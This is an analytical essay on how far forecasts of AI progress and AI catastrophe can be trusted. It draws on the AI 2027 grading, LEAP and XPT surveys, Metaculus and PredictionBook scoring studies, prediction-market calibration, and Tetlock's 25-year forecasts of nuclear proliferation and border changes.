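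The AI 2027 scenario is a single story with no probabilities, so it can't be given a Brier score. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) instead compares the pace of real progress with the pace in the scenario. It estimates that progress on the measurable predictions was roughly 65% as fast as predicted, and judges most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. Some of the qualitative predictions were easy because they described training methods that AI companies already used when the scenario was published.

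The individual results vary widely. The story had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue came to about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion months later than a leading company's did in the story. The result for METR's 80% time horizon depends on which version of the forecast graph is used. Progress was at 66% of the pace in the graph as first published, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace in a corrected version.

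The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. The authors averaged within categories first because seven of their 15 measurable predictions concerned computing power. A plain average of all 15 would have been 75%, and the median was 84%. They chose the method that made their scenario look less accurate, which counts in favor of their honesty, but nobody outside the group chose the predictions or the method.

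In a later update, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace and used 75% as a working figure. Part of the increase came from dropping the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including the SWE-bench miss. The project also acknowledged new failures. It said its biggest error was its prediction about public attention to AI, judging by the survey it had chosen to measure it. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened.

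Events that fall behind the scenario don't always contradict what its authors believed. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for AI that surpasses human programmers was 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate than the end of 2028, the output of the group's model at the time. The authors' forecasts then moved later during 2025, but in early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an AI that a company would value above its entire staff of programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

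Others overshot by much more. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, a claim that *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false. Forecasters erred in both directions. LEAP's experts underestimated progress in programming, AI 2027 overestimated the overall pace, and the AI Digest respondents came close on most benchmarks.

### From underestimated capability to underestimated catastrophe

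Many people who worry about AI argue from errors like LEAP's that if experts and superforecasters keep underestimating what AI can do, their low forecasts of catastrophe must be too low as well. Whether this follows depends on why those forecasts are low.

Ignoring catastrophes caused by weaker AI, a long-range catastrophe forecast is the product of two probabilities:

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(very capable AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given such AI)

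Dina and Erik both put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. Dina thinks very capable AI is unlikely to arrive this century but would be quite dangerous if it did. Erik expects it to arrive but thinks people will probably keep it under control. Suppose a series of surprising benchmark results then leads both to raise their probability that very capable AI arrives this century to 95%.

| | Very capable AI by 2100 | Catastrophe given such AI | Original forecast | Forecast after the correction |
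|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 20% | 10% | 2% | 9.5% |
| Erik | 80% | 2.5% | 2% | 2.4% |

Dina's forecast rises almost fivefold, while Erik's hardly changes, so the argument from underestimated capability is good against Dina but weak against Erik. It also doesn't test either forecaster's second probability, because programming test scores can't show whether Dina's 10% is far too high or Erik's 2.5% is far too low.

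LEAP's recent answers look more like Erik's. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panelists how likely it was that most of them would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. Even if the correct figure is 100%, correcting it would raise a catastrophe forecast by only a quarter. The superforecasters' 2% in the XPT would become 2.5% and the experts' 12% would become 15%, so the experts' forecast would still be six times as high.

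This calculation combines answers that different panels gave four years apart, and the XPT's superforecasters may have been much more doubtful about AGI in 2022. If they were, part of their 2% was Dina's kind of mistake, and they should have raised it since. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, LEAP superforecasters who answered both times raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89, on a scale where 7 means the technology of a decade and 8 the technology of a century. The experts' average moved about half as far. But the first probability alone could explain the gap between 2% and 12% only if the XPT superforecasters had put the chance of very capable AI by 2100 at about 17% or less.

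Correcting the first probability matters much more for earlier dates. Assuming most panelists come to agree that AGI exists, the median expert gives a 25% chance that they do so by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying by the 80% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. If everything happens eleven years earlier, the chance of AGI by 2039 doubles to 40%, and a forecast of catastrophe by 2039 also doubles if the second probability stays the same. But the chance of AGI by 2100 can rise only from 80% to at most 100%. Evidence that AI is arriving early is therefore a stronger reason to worry sooner than to raise a forecast for the whole century.

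A defender of the argument can reply that the two probabilities are connected. If very capable AI arrives in 2035 instead of 2060, researchers and governments have 25 fewer years to learn how to control it. Erik might therefore double his second probability to 5%, raising his forecast to almost 5%. That seems reasonable, but the doubling depends on how useful the lost years would have been. No forecast about LiveCodeBench Pro or METR's time horizons tests this.

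Another reply is that the errors share a cause. A forecaster who was wrong about programming because they generally expect little change might underestimate the danger for the same reason. If so, the same people should also underestimate the consequences of AI, but there is little evidence so far either way. The AI Digest respondents underestimated revenue and the increase in biological and chemical risk but overestimated public concern, and they were already unusually worried about AI. Their error on biological and chemical risk is the scored result closest to the second probability, but it concerned OpenAI's judgment that a model could help someone build a weapon, and a catastrophe also requires that someone tries and that the defenses fail.

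The same reasoning applies to people who dismiss the danger because AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the AI Futures Project calculated that progress at 65% of the predicted pace would put the rise to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030 instead of during 2027. A delay of one to three years hardly affects the chance of very capable AI by 2100 and is not evidence that such AI would be safe.

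LEAP has since begun to ask about harm directly. In its ninth survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists forecast the chance that AI will directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. They also forecast financial losses from cybercrime and the likelihood of a smaller harmful event caused by AI. The outcomes of the cybercrime and smaller-event questions will show whether the people who underestimated AI's programming ability also underestimate the damage it does.

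## Platform data on accuracy and time to resolution

The second premise of the transfer claim is that forecasting skill extends to horizons of decades. Neither Metaculus, which opened in 2015, nor PredictionBook, a similar site from 2008, is old enough for a direct test. But the two sites hold thousands of forecasts with horizons between a day and a few years. These data show no consistent decline in accuracy as the horizon lengthens, and on one site the longer-range forecasts scored better, which makes it hard to estimate how accurate forecasts would be at 75 years.

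### Three comparisons that give different answers

Researchers can test whether accuracy falls as time to resolution increases by comparing long questions with short ones, early forecasts with late ones on the same question, or all forecasts after adjusting for each question's difficulty. These comparisons can give different results even on the same set of forecasts.

Suppose a site has a one-month question on whether the favorite will win a close election and a three-year question on whether a certain country will leave the European Union. The favorite wins, and the country stays.

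| | Forecast | Brier score | Difference from the question's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election, a month ahead | 50% | 0.25 | +0.08 |
| Election, final week | 70% | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| Leaving the EU, three years ahead | 20% | 0.04 | +0.015 |
| Leaving the EU, final week | 10% | 0.01 | −0.015 |

On both questions, the early forecast scored worse than the late one. Comparing the two questions misleadingly suggests that the distant future is easier to predict, because the three-year question has a better average score (0.025) than the one-month question (0.17). Pooling the four raw scores is also misleading, since the forecast made three years ahead scored better than the one made in the week of the election. The last column adjusts for difficulty by subtracting each question's average, and the early forecasts are again worse.

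### Hobbyist forecasts on two sites

*Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the pseudonymous analyst niplav, examined 557 questions from Metaculus and 13,356 from PredictionBook. PredictionBook is an older, less formal site where any user could judge whether a prediction had come true.

Longer-running questions scored slightly better on PredictionBook. The correlation between a question's duration and its Brier score was −0.05, which is tiny but, with so many questions, very unlikely to be chance. On Metaculus the correlation was −0.01, which could easily be chance, and it became +0.02 when niplav later obtained fuller data on 916 questions. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) found similarly small correlations of 0.01 on 1,374 Metaculus questions and 0.03 on 33 questions about AI. The surprising result therefore comes from PredictionBook alone. On Metaculus, a question's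 duration is practically no help in predicting how well the crowd will do on it, which fits Prieto's failure to find a clear effect of horizon in the tournament data.

On both sites, niplav found that early forecasts were generally less accurate than later ones on the same question. On Metaculus, each extra day before resolution added about 0.003 to the Brier score on average. That rate can't continue over long periods, because a year would add about 1, the worst possible score. Much of the measured difference probably comes from the last days or weeks of a question, when news settles the answer.

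A reader of an early version of the study then made the third comparison, subtracting each question's average as in the example above. Forecasts from further ahead did worse on both sites, though the effect was very small. It was statistically significant, but the test overstates the significance because it treated the forecasts as independent when many were on the same question. This result is still probably the best short answer available from the two sites, but it mostly concerns horizons of months. Half of the forecasts in niplav's data were made within about four months of resolution, and three-quarters within a year.

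### Good scores on unlikely events

PredictionBook's result is less mysterious if long questions tend to ask about things that are unlikely to happen. Suppose 5% of the events in some group happen, and a forecaster gives each of them a 10% chance. The expected Brier score is

0.05 × (0.10 − 1)² + 0.95 × (0.10 − 0)² = 0.0405 + 0.0095 = 0.05

A score of 0.05 looks excellent beside the 0.108 that Metaculus reports for its crowd on questions resolved in 2021. But always answering 5% would score 0.0475. The forecaster has shown no ability to tell the events apart and has doubled every risk, yet the score is only 0.0025 worse. Always answering 0% would also score 0.05, so the Brier score can't distinguish someone who doubles the risk from someone who denies that it exists, which is the difference people most want to know about on a question about human extinction.

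Charles Dillon, who had reviewed Metaculus's AI questions, also studied how forecast accuracy varies with time to resolution, in work for the research organization Rethink Priorities. He collected 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts and calculated what each group of forecasts would have scored if its probabilities had been perfectly calibrated.

| Time to resolution | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected score if calibrated | Difference |
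|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 0.024 |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 0.023 |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 0.023 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 | 0.022 |

The expected score falls when people give probabilities closer to 0% or 100%. From the top row to the bottom row, the actual score improves by 0.022 and the expected score by 0.020. Forecasts are therefore hardly any closer to perfect calibration at long range, and nearly all of the apparent gain comes from more extreme probabilities, most of them low.

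### Overestimating "yes"

Dillon's calibration curves show that events happened less often than PredictionBook users had forecast, and that the gap grew with time to resolution. The average score does not show this bias. More than a year before resolution, every group of users, including those with over 100 forecasts, overestimated the chance of events they rated above 60% likely. The Metaculus crowd was very well calibrated within a year of resolution. At longer horizons it also expected too many events to happen, though it had made few confident forecasts of "yes" that far ahead.

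Dillon suggests that forecasters neglect base rates. Most PredictionBook questions were about whether a particular event would happen, and people may hesitate to give a very low probability to an event that sounds plausible and still has years in which to happen. AI catastrophe by 2100 fits that description, at least to people who worry about it, so a skeptic could fairly cite this bias as a reason to think that forecasts of it are too high.

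The size of the bias is much harder to use. Dillon fitted a correction for each horizon to half of the forecasts by experienced users. A forecast of 50% became about 45% for horizons under a year and 32% for those over five years. For the longest group, the formula was

corrected probability = 0.859 × forecast − 0.109

This formula turns any forecast below about 13% into a negative number, so it gives no usable answer for the superforecasters' 2% or the AI experts' 12% in the XPT. Dillon presented the corrections only as a rough guide to the direction of the error. When he tried them on the other half of the forecasts, those with horizons beyond a year still didn't look well calibrated.

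Part of the bias may also arise because these studies measure a forecast's horizon back from the date the question actually resolved. A question about whether something will happen within ten years can resolve yes at any time, but no only at the end. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 such events a 50% chance at the start, and the 50 that happen are spread evenly over the decade. Then 25 questions resolve yes in the first five years, 25 in the next five, and 50 resolve no at the end. Of the 75 forecasts with horizons over five years, only a third resolved yes, so perfectly calibrated forecasters appear to have overestimated the chance of yes.

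Questions tied to a fixed date, such as who will win a scheduled election, don't have this problem. Dillon's analysis doesn't separate them from questions with deadlines, so it can't show how much of the bias is real. This weakens the skeptic's argument, which still gives a reason to suspect that catastrophe forecasts are too high but doesn't establish by how much.

### The Metaculus crowd at one month, one year and five years

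Grilo, an outside analyst, described Metaculus's AI forecasts as close to random. In the discussion of that analysis, Grilo also listed the crowd's scores at fixed times before resolution.

| Time before resolution | All questions | Brier score | AI questions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 1,710 | 0.092 | 46 | 0.198 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 40 | 0.205 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 | 21 | 0.240 |
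| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 | 13 | 0.254 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 | 1 | 0.292 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 | – | – |

Across all topics, the crowd's forecasts get steadily less accurate as the time to resolution grows to one year, but they remain far more accurate than always answering 50%. Accuracy then improves at three years and falls sharply at five. On AI questions, the crowd does no better than always answering 50% a year ahead, which is a reason to doubt its AI forecasts for 2100.

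However, each row covers a different set of questions. A question open for six months can count toward the one-month score but not the one-year score, so each row includes only the longer-lived questions from the row above. Grilo found that longer-lived questions resolve yes somewhat less often, which makes a low Brier score easier to achieve. This could explain why the crowd's accuracy appears to recover at three years.

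Chance could explain the sharp drop in accuracy at five years. If scores vary between questions about as much as they did in Lu's sample of language-model forecasts, the crowd's true average five years ahead could plausibly be between 0.13 and 0.43. The lower end would be better than the one-year score, and the upper end would be much worse than guessing. The same calculation for the 13 AI questions gives a range of about 0.13 to 0.37, so the apparent decline in accuracy on AI questions between one month and one year could easily also be chance.

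Even these ranges are too narrow, because the eight questions weren't independent. Metaculus opened in 2015 and Grilo collected the data in March 2023, so every forecast scored five years ahead must have been made before the spring of 2018, on a question that resolved in 2020 or later. Dillon gives the pandemic as an example of a shock that would have upset forecasts on many topics at once. Eight questions from one short period are little more than a single observation of how the world can change in five years.

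By contrast, the Metaculus Prediction, a retired aggregate that gave more weight to forecasters with good records, showed hardly any decline to extrapolate. It scored 0.106 a month ahead, 0.111 a year ahead and 0.104 three years ahead. On the 13 AI questions, it scored 0.107 a year ahead, against the crowd's 0.254. Only one AI question had a forecast from three years ahead. On that question, the crowd scored 0.292 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.007, meaning they gave the actual outcome probabilities of about 46% and 92% respectively. The contrast suggests that the better forecasters' advantage lasts for at least a year. This gives the transfer claim some support, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only 13 questions.

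Metaculus has many long-range questions. In Grilo's data, the average time from publication to actual or scheduled resolution was about 28 years for all questions and 30 years for those on AI. When a reader hoped to use Metaculus forecasts of global catastrophe, Grilo replied that their reliability was hard to know because the track record didn't yet cover long-range questions.

### Prices in prediction markets

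Prediction markets have produced much more data, including data from 2025. One complication is that traders, unlike Metaculus forecasters, must put up money and wait for any payout.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, analyzed over 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets that lasted more than a month. Shortly before the outcome, prices matched how often events occurred reasonably well. Further ahead, prices for both likely and unlikely events were too close to 50%.

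Their explanation is that traders want a return for tying up their money until a contract resolves. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 90 cents, and traders want a 10% return. A buyer has to believe that the event is at least 99% likely (0.90 × 1.1), so someone who is 95% sure stays out. A trader betting against the event puts up only 10 cents and will do so if they believe the chance is below 89%. The wait therefore deters more people from betting on the event than against it, and the price falls below the probability that traders as a whole assign to it.

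Newer data show the same compression. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest exchanges of this kind, up to the end of 2025. Le estimated how far prices had to be stretched to match the outcomes, using

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds implied by the price

where the odds are p / (1 − p). If a is zero, a slope b of 1 means that prices are calibrated, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the average slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead. With a slope of 1.32, a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of about 5%, the same overestimate as in the earlier example. The slope beyond a month also varied by subject, from 0.96 for entertainment to 1.74 for sports, and AI was not one of the six subjects. Anyone correcting a price would need to know which slope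 applies. Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95, where most forecasts of catastrophe would lie, and put everything beyond a month into one group.

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, give a finer breakdown for Polymarket. The Brier score rose from 0.032 within 30 days of settlement to 0.085 at two to four months and 0.107 beyond six months. This rise is more informative than the scores themselves, which make Polymarket look more accurate than it is. The sample includes only markets in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for a week, and it excludes those that later reversed sharply.

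Polymarket once had a market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, and for months a bet that he wouldn't cost about 96 cents. The 4-cent discount makes more sense as a return of about 4.2% for locking up money for most of a year than as a 4% chance of the Second Coming. Gebele and Matthes estimated the discount for locked-up money from nearly certain contracts. Correcting for it removed between 48% and 88% of the growth over time in the gap between price and outcome for such contracts. But it improved the Brier score beyond six months by less than 1%, so locked-up money explains very little of the general loss of accuracy.

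This distortion would be much larger in a market on human survival to 2100. If traders wanted a 4% annual return and their stakes earned no interest, a dollar they were certain to receive in 75 years would be worth about 5 cents today, so the price would mostly reflect that rate of return. Metaculus users don't tie up money, so their forecasts avoid it, and the bias found in markets doesn't necessarily apply to them.

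### Why the curve can't be extended to 75 years

niplav tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become useless, defined as a Brier score of 0.24, almost the same as always answering 50%. The estimates came from fitting two standard curves, both of which rise with time and level off at 0.25.

| Data | Logistic curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, all forecasts pooled | 3.7 years | 75 days |
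| PredictionBook, all forecasts pooled | 18 years | under 2 hours |
| Metaculus, average over separate questions | 5 × 10²⁰ years | 4.4 years |
| PredictionBook, average over separate questions | 10²¹ years | 123 years |

Some of these numbers are absurd, and niplav warned readers not to believe them too much. For the pooled Metaculus forecasts, the two curves fit the data about equally well, with mean squared errors of 0.031 and 0.035, but the limit from one is almost 18 times as far away as the limit from the other. The estimated limit therefore depends on the choice of curve, and it is hard to choose between them using forecasts from only the first few years.

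Grilo's scores raise the same difficulty. The crowd scored 0.112 at one month and 0.145 at one year. A straight line through these two points adds 0.036 per year, while a logarithmic curve adds 0.033 each time the horizon grows twelvefold.

| | 3 years | 5 years | 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.217 | 0.289 | 2.8 |
| Logarithmic curve | 0.160 | 0.166 | 0.202 |
| Actual score | 0.133 | 0.278 | unknown |

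The straight line predicts that the crowd's forecasts become worthless after about four years, and it later gives impossible Brier scores, above the maximum of 1. The logarithmic curve predicts that the forecasts will still be better than a coin toss in 2100. The three-year result fits the logarithmic curve better, while the five-year result fits the line better but depends on only eight questions.

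Accuracy also need not decline smoothly. niplav gives the example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another. Its motion is chaotic, so its position is hard to predict a few seconds ahead, but after an hour it will almost certainly be hanging still. Some social questions may resemble this, and others may become unpredictable only after decades, once slow changes have built up. We can't tell from three-year forecasts which kind of question AI catastrophe is.

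Even if we knew the right curve, a predicted average score for the year 2100, good or bad, would not show whether 2% is too high or too low for extinction. Average scores also depend on how often the events happen. A curve that levels off at 0.25 describes ignorance about events that happen half the time. For events that happen 5% of the time, a forecaster who knows only the base rate scores 0.0475, as in the earlier example, and would look highly skilled by that curve.

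The curves also describe the average forecast, so they don't show whether the best short-range forecasters remain the best at long range, which is what people who cite a track record want to know. Dillon called this question important, but his study couldn't answer it. As more questions resolve, Metaculus could compare the same people's accuracy at horizons of five and ten years. For much longer horizons, the only forecasts anyone can score today are those recorded decades ago, including some that looked 25 years ahead.

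## Forecasts made a decade or more ahead and checked afterwards

In 1988 and again in 1997, the political scientist Philip Tetlock asked people who followed world politics to make forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored them. The study is probably the most direct test so far of the second premise, that forecasting skill extends to forecasts made decades ahead. It is small because Tetlock's main project concerned forecasts a few years ahead and few people expected to find any skill at 25 years.

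### Nuclear weapons and national borders

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would officially declare itself a nuclear power after at least one verifiable test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change, through either secession or a shift in the boundary with a neighbor. Tetlock and colleagues counted 15 people as specialists on proliferation (four in 1988 and eleven in 1997) and nine as specialists on borders, based on the forecasters' own reports of their work.

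The researchers wanted topics where change is slow but does happen, and they left out countries like Iceland that nobody expected to build a bomb. Within 25 years, 12% of the proliferation questions (5 of 42) and 23% of the border questions (9 of 40) resolved yes. The proliferation events were the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and the North Korean test of 2006. Pakistan and North Korea count twice because both groups made forecasts about them.

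Forecasters had to give probabilities in multiples of 10%, from 0% to 100%, and to answer 0% for anything they thought was below 5%. As a result, 65% of all answers were 0%. On this scale, the XPT superforecasters' 2% chance of an AI catastrophe would have become 0% and the AI experts' 12% would have become 10%. Even a perfect record on these questions couldn't show that a forecaster can tell a 2% risk from a 0.2% risk.

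| Brier score | Specialists | Other forecasters | Always the base rate | Always 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

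The table's base-rate forecasts use the actual number of events that happened, which nobody knew in 1988 or 1997, so beating them is a real achievement. Averaged over the three horizons, proliferation specialists scored 0.034 and everyone else 0.057. The specialists were mainly better at discrimination. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the events that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialists had no advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092 for everyone else.

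### How quickly the skill faded

Each extra year of horizon added about 0.002 to the Brier score on proliferation and 0.005 on borders. Some increase is unavoidable because more events happen over a longer period, which gives forecasters more chances to miss one. The base-rate column adjusts for this. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third below the base-rate score at five years but only about an eighth below it at 25. The proliferation specialists' error at 25 years was still only half the base-rate score.

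How far ahead forecasters can predict with skill therefore depends on the subject. Tetlock and colleagues suggest a plausible reason, which is that scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than anyone understands why borders move. A country also needs years to develop a nuclear weapon, and in 1997 it was widely known which countries were trying.

Some of the apparent 25-year skill is skill at shorter range. Pakistan tested its weapons only a year after the 1997 forecasts, yet the test counts in favor of forecasters at 5, 10 and 25 years. Only one of the five proliferation events, North Korea's test, came more than ten years after a forecast, and only for the 13 people who made forecasts in 1988. The study provides very little evidence about whether anyone can foresee a new nuclear power 11 to 25 years ahead. It provides much more evidence that specialists could identify countries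 that would still not have declared a bomb after 25 years.

The results fit the transfer claim. The group that was ahead at five years on proliferation was also ahead at 25, and on borders neither group was ahead at either horizon. But people gave all three forecasts at the same sitting, and an event in the first five years counts at every horizon, so some of this agreement came from the study's design. Tetlock and colleagues compared groups, and didn't show that the individuals with the best five-year scores also had the best 25-year scores.

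Averaging the forecasts helped most at 25 years, and the average beat most of the individual forecasters. This somewhat supports using a crowd's forecast at long range, although averaging only removes errors that differ between people and leaves any error that everyone shares.

### Were the specialists alarmists?

Tetlock and colleagues did not find that specialists exaggerate the dangers they study, though they had expected to. This supposed exaggeration is a common reason for discounting AI experts' estimates of catastrophe. When proliferation specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring that it had a nuclear bomb, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for other forecasters. In 25-year forecasts, both groups overestimated proliferation on average, though the specialists did so by less. Both groups underestimated border changes by three or four percentage points,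 so the tendency to expect too many events, seen among PredictionBook users, isn't universal.

This is a reason not to dismiss the AI experts' 12% as professional alarmism, but it is far from showing that they are right and the superforecasters wrong. The study's non-specialists were well-educated generalists who, unlike superforecasters, had not been selected for accuracy. Specialist knowledge also gave no advantage on questions about borders. To use the study in support of the AI experts, one would have to argue that AI catastrophe resembles nuclear proliferation more than secession and war. A case could be made for either comparison, since catastrophe depends both on engineering and on what governments and companies do.

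The larger problem is that the study covers only slow change. The researchers concede that they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". A forecaster who assumed in 1997 that most countries would keep their borders and not acquire nuclear weapons did quite well. Assuming little change would have worked badly for AI benchmarks, where scores have gone from near zero to near the maximum in a couple of years. The researchers also excluded unprecedented events from the main scores by requiring that between 5% and 25% of the events on a subject happen within 25 years.

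They nevertheless extended their curves to 50 and 100 years. In this projection, shortly after the 50-year mark, border forecasts become as bad as always answering 50%, while the specialists' proliferation forecasts remain better than that for a century. The projection has the same weaknesses as niplav's. Many other curves would fit the same few points, and answering 50% is easy to beat on questions that mostly resolve no.

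### Adding up a risk over many years

A small yearly risk becomes large if it continues for long enough. If an event has the probability f in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

In an example from Tetlock and colleagues, a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war becomes a 63.4% chance over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). People who add up the yearly risks get 100%, which is too high. Others stay at about 1% because they judge how dangerous the situation feels and forget how long it will last.

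The researchers used each person's five-year forecast to calculate what they should have forecast for 10 and 25 years. If the risk stays constant, someone who gives an event a 20% chance in five years should give it 36% in ten and 67% in 25. People's forecasts differed from this formula by an average of 8 percentage points, and from simple addition by 10. Forecasters evidently understood that risk accumulates, but most of those who began at 10% or more didn't raise their later forecasts enough. Proliferation specialists came closest to the formula.

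The coarse scale makes this hard to interpret for low risks. Someone who believed the risk was 4% over five years had to answer 0%. The correct 25-year figure would be about 18%, which rounds to 20% on the scale, but the formula gives zero when applied to the recorded 0%.

The same formula can turn long-range catastrophe forecasts into yearly risks. Between 2022 and 2100, the superforecasters' 2% corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.026% a year, and the AI experts' 12% to about 0.16%. If people who forecast AI catastrophe also adjust too little for time, their figures for 2100 are too low compared with their figures for the next few years, but the near-term figures could equally be too high. Constant risk is also a poor assumption for AI, because nearly everyone expects the danger to depend on how capable the systems become. For both reasons, the formula is not much use for correcting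 a forecast, though it is a good check on whether the forecaster has thought about time at all.

### A nuclear-war question that runs to 2097

In 1997, Tetlock also asked for the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. This is the question in the study most like one about AI catastrophe, because nobody had done so since 1945 and the final answer will come long after most of the forecasters have died.

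| Average forecast | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Other forecasters | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat before 2022, so the specialists scored better on the first two horizons. If the transfer claim is right, we should now give their 50- and 100-year forecasts more weight. But doing so would make little difference, because the two groups gave almost the same answers for those horizons.

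The formula helps explain why the groups converged. If the 25-year risk continued unchanged, the specialists' 11% would become 37% over a century, close to the 40% they gave. The non-specialists gave only 42%, though their 18% would become 55%. This check is rough because averages hide differences between people, but the non-specialists may have arrived at a similar figure partly because they failed to add up their own risks.

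It is also unclear how much credit the specialists deserve for their better scores. When an event doesn't happen, whoever gave it the lower probability scores better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have had the worse average log score, −3.21 against −2.63. They add that we can't know whether the real risk was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war would have been 28%.

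A general belief about deterrence did predict the forecasts. People who thought deterrence was fragile gave higher probabilities of nuclear war, and the correlation grew from 0.55 for the 10-year forecasts to 0.77 for the 100-year ones. With only 34 people, the increase could be due to chance. But it makes sense that forecasters without relevant news or trends would rely more heavily on a theory of how the world works. If forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100 work the same way, they mostly reflect the forecaster's theory, and a good score on questions about the next year is weak evidence that the theory is right.

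### What Tetlock's 2005 book found

Tetlock and colleagues reject the common reading of his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) as proof that forecasts more than about five years ahead are worthless. They point out that the book presented no data bearing directly on the question. It did find that specialists had trouble beating people from other fields. They also had trouble beating simple extrapolation on subjects such as economic indicators and changes of leader. But the book mostly scored forecasts of one to five years, because only a few of the 10-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due by then.

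Tetlock is partly to blame for the misunderstanding, because he wrote with Dan Gardner in 2015 that the accuracy of the experts in this research had "declined toward chance five years out". Luke Muehlhauser went back to the book's figures for Open Philanthropy's 2019 review, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, and found a smaller decline than he had expected. The typical gap between the experts' probabilities and the actual frequencies grew from about 15 percentage points for forecasts of one or two years to about 16 for longer ones, usually three to five years. The share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted fell from about 16% to 13%. Non-experts were slightly better calibrated at the longer horizon.

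Muehlhauser also reproduced unpublished results from Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, the tournament that identified the first superforecasters. About a year before questions closed, ordinary forecasters were no better than chance at putting the right answer above 50%. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. This is good evidence that their advantage lasts for a year. Muehlhauser thought the results were compatible with a slow decline after that, but they can't show how accurate superforecasters are over longer periods.

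### Why older forecasts teach so little

Muehlhauser concluded that most of the many predictions governments, think tanks and futurists made in the 1960s and 1970s can't be scored in any useful way. For example, a 1964 forecast said "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988 but didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast would be. Few forecasters attached probabilities to their predictions, and nobody collected laypeople's predictions or drew a trend line at the time for comparison. Often nobody planned to check the results, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

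Open Philanthropy then paid for a new study, Mullins (2018), meant to collect at least 400 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. It had its own problems, mainly because it treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. For example, a 1978 forecast was that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would be employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, which most people would consider a near miss, but the study counted the forecast as wrong because employment had already reached 55% in 1985. Another forecast was that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, and it isn't clear when that could be said to first happen. Muehlhauser advised against drawing any major conclusions from the study.

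### Hit rates of futurists

Other researchers have counted how many of a futurist's predictions came true. In their book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technologies they expected by that year. Richard Albright checked the list in 2002 and judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. Open Philanthropy considers his check reasonable.

Whether a 45% hit rate is good depends on how confident the authors were. Muehlhauser interprets them as 90% to 95% sure. At 90% confidence, their Brier score would be 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time. The same list would have been perfectly calibrated if they had given each forecast a 45% chance.

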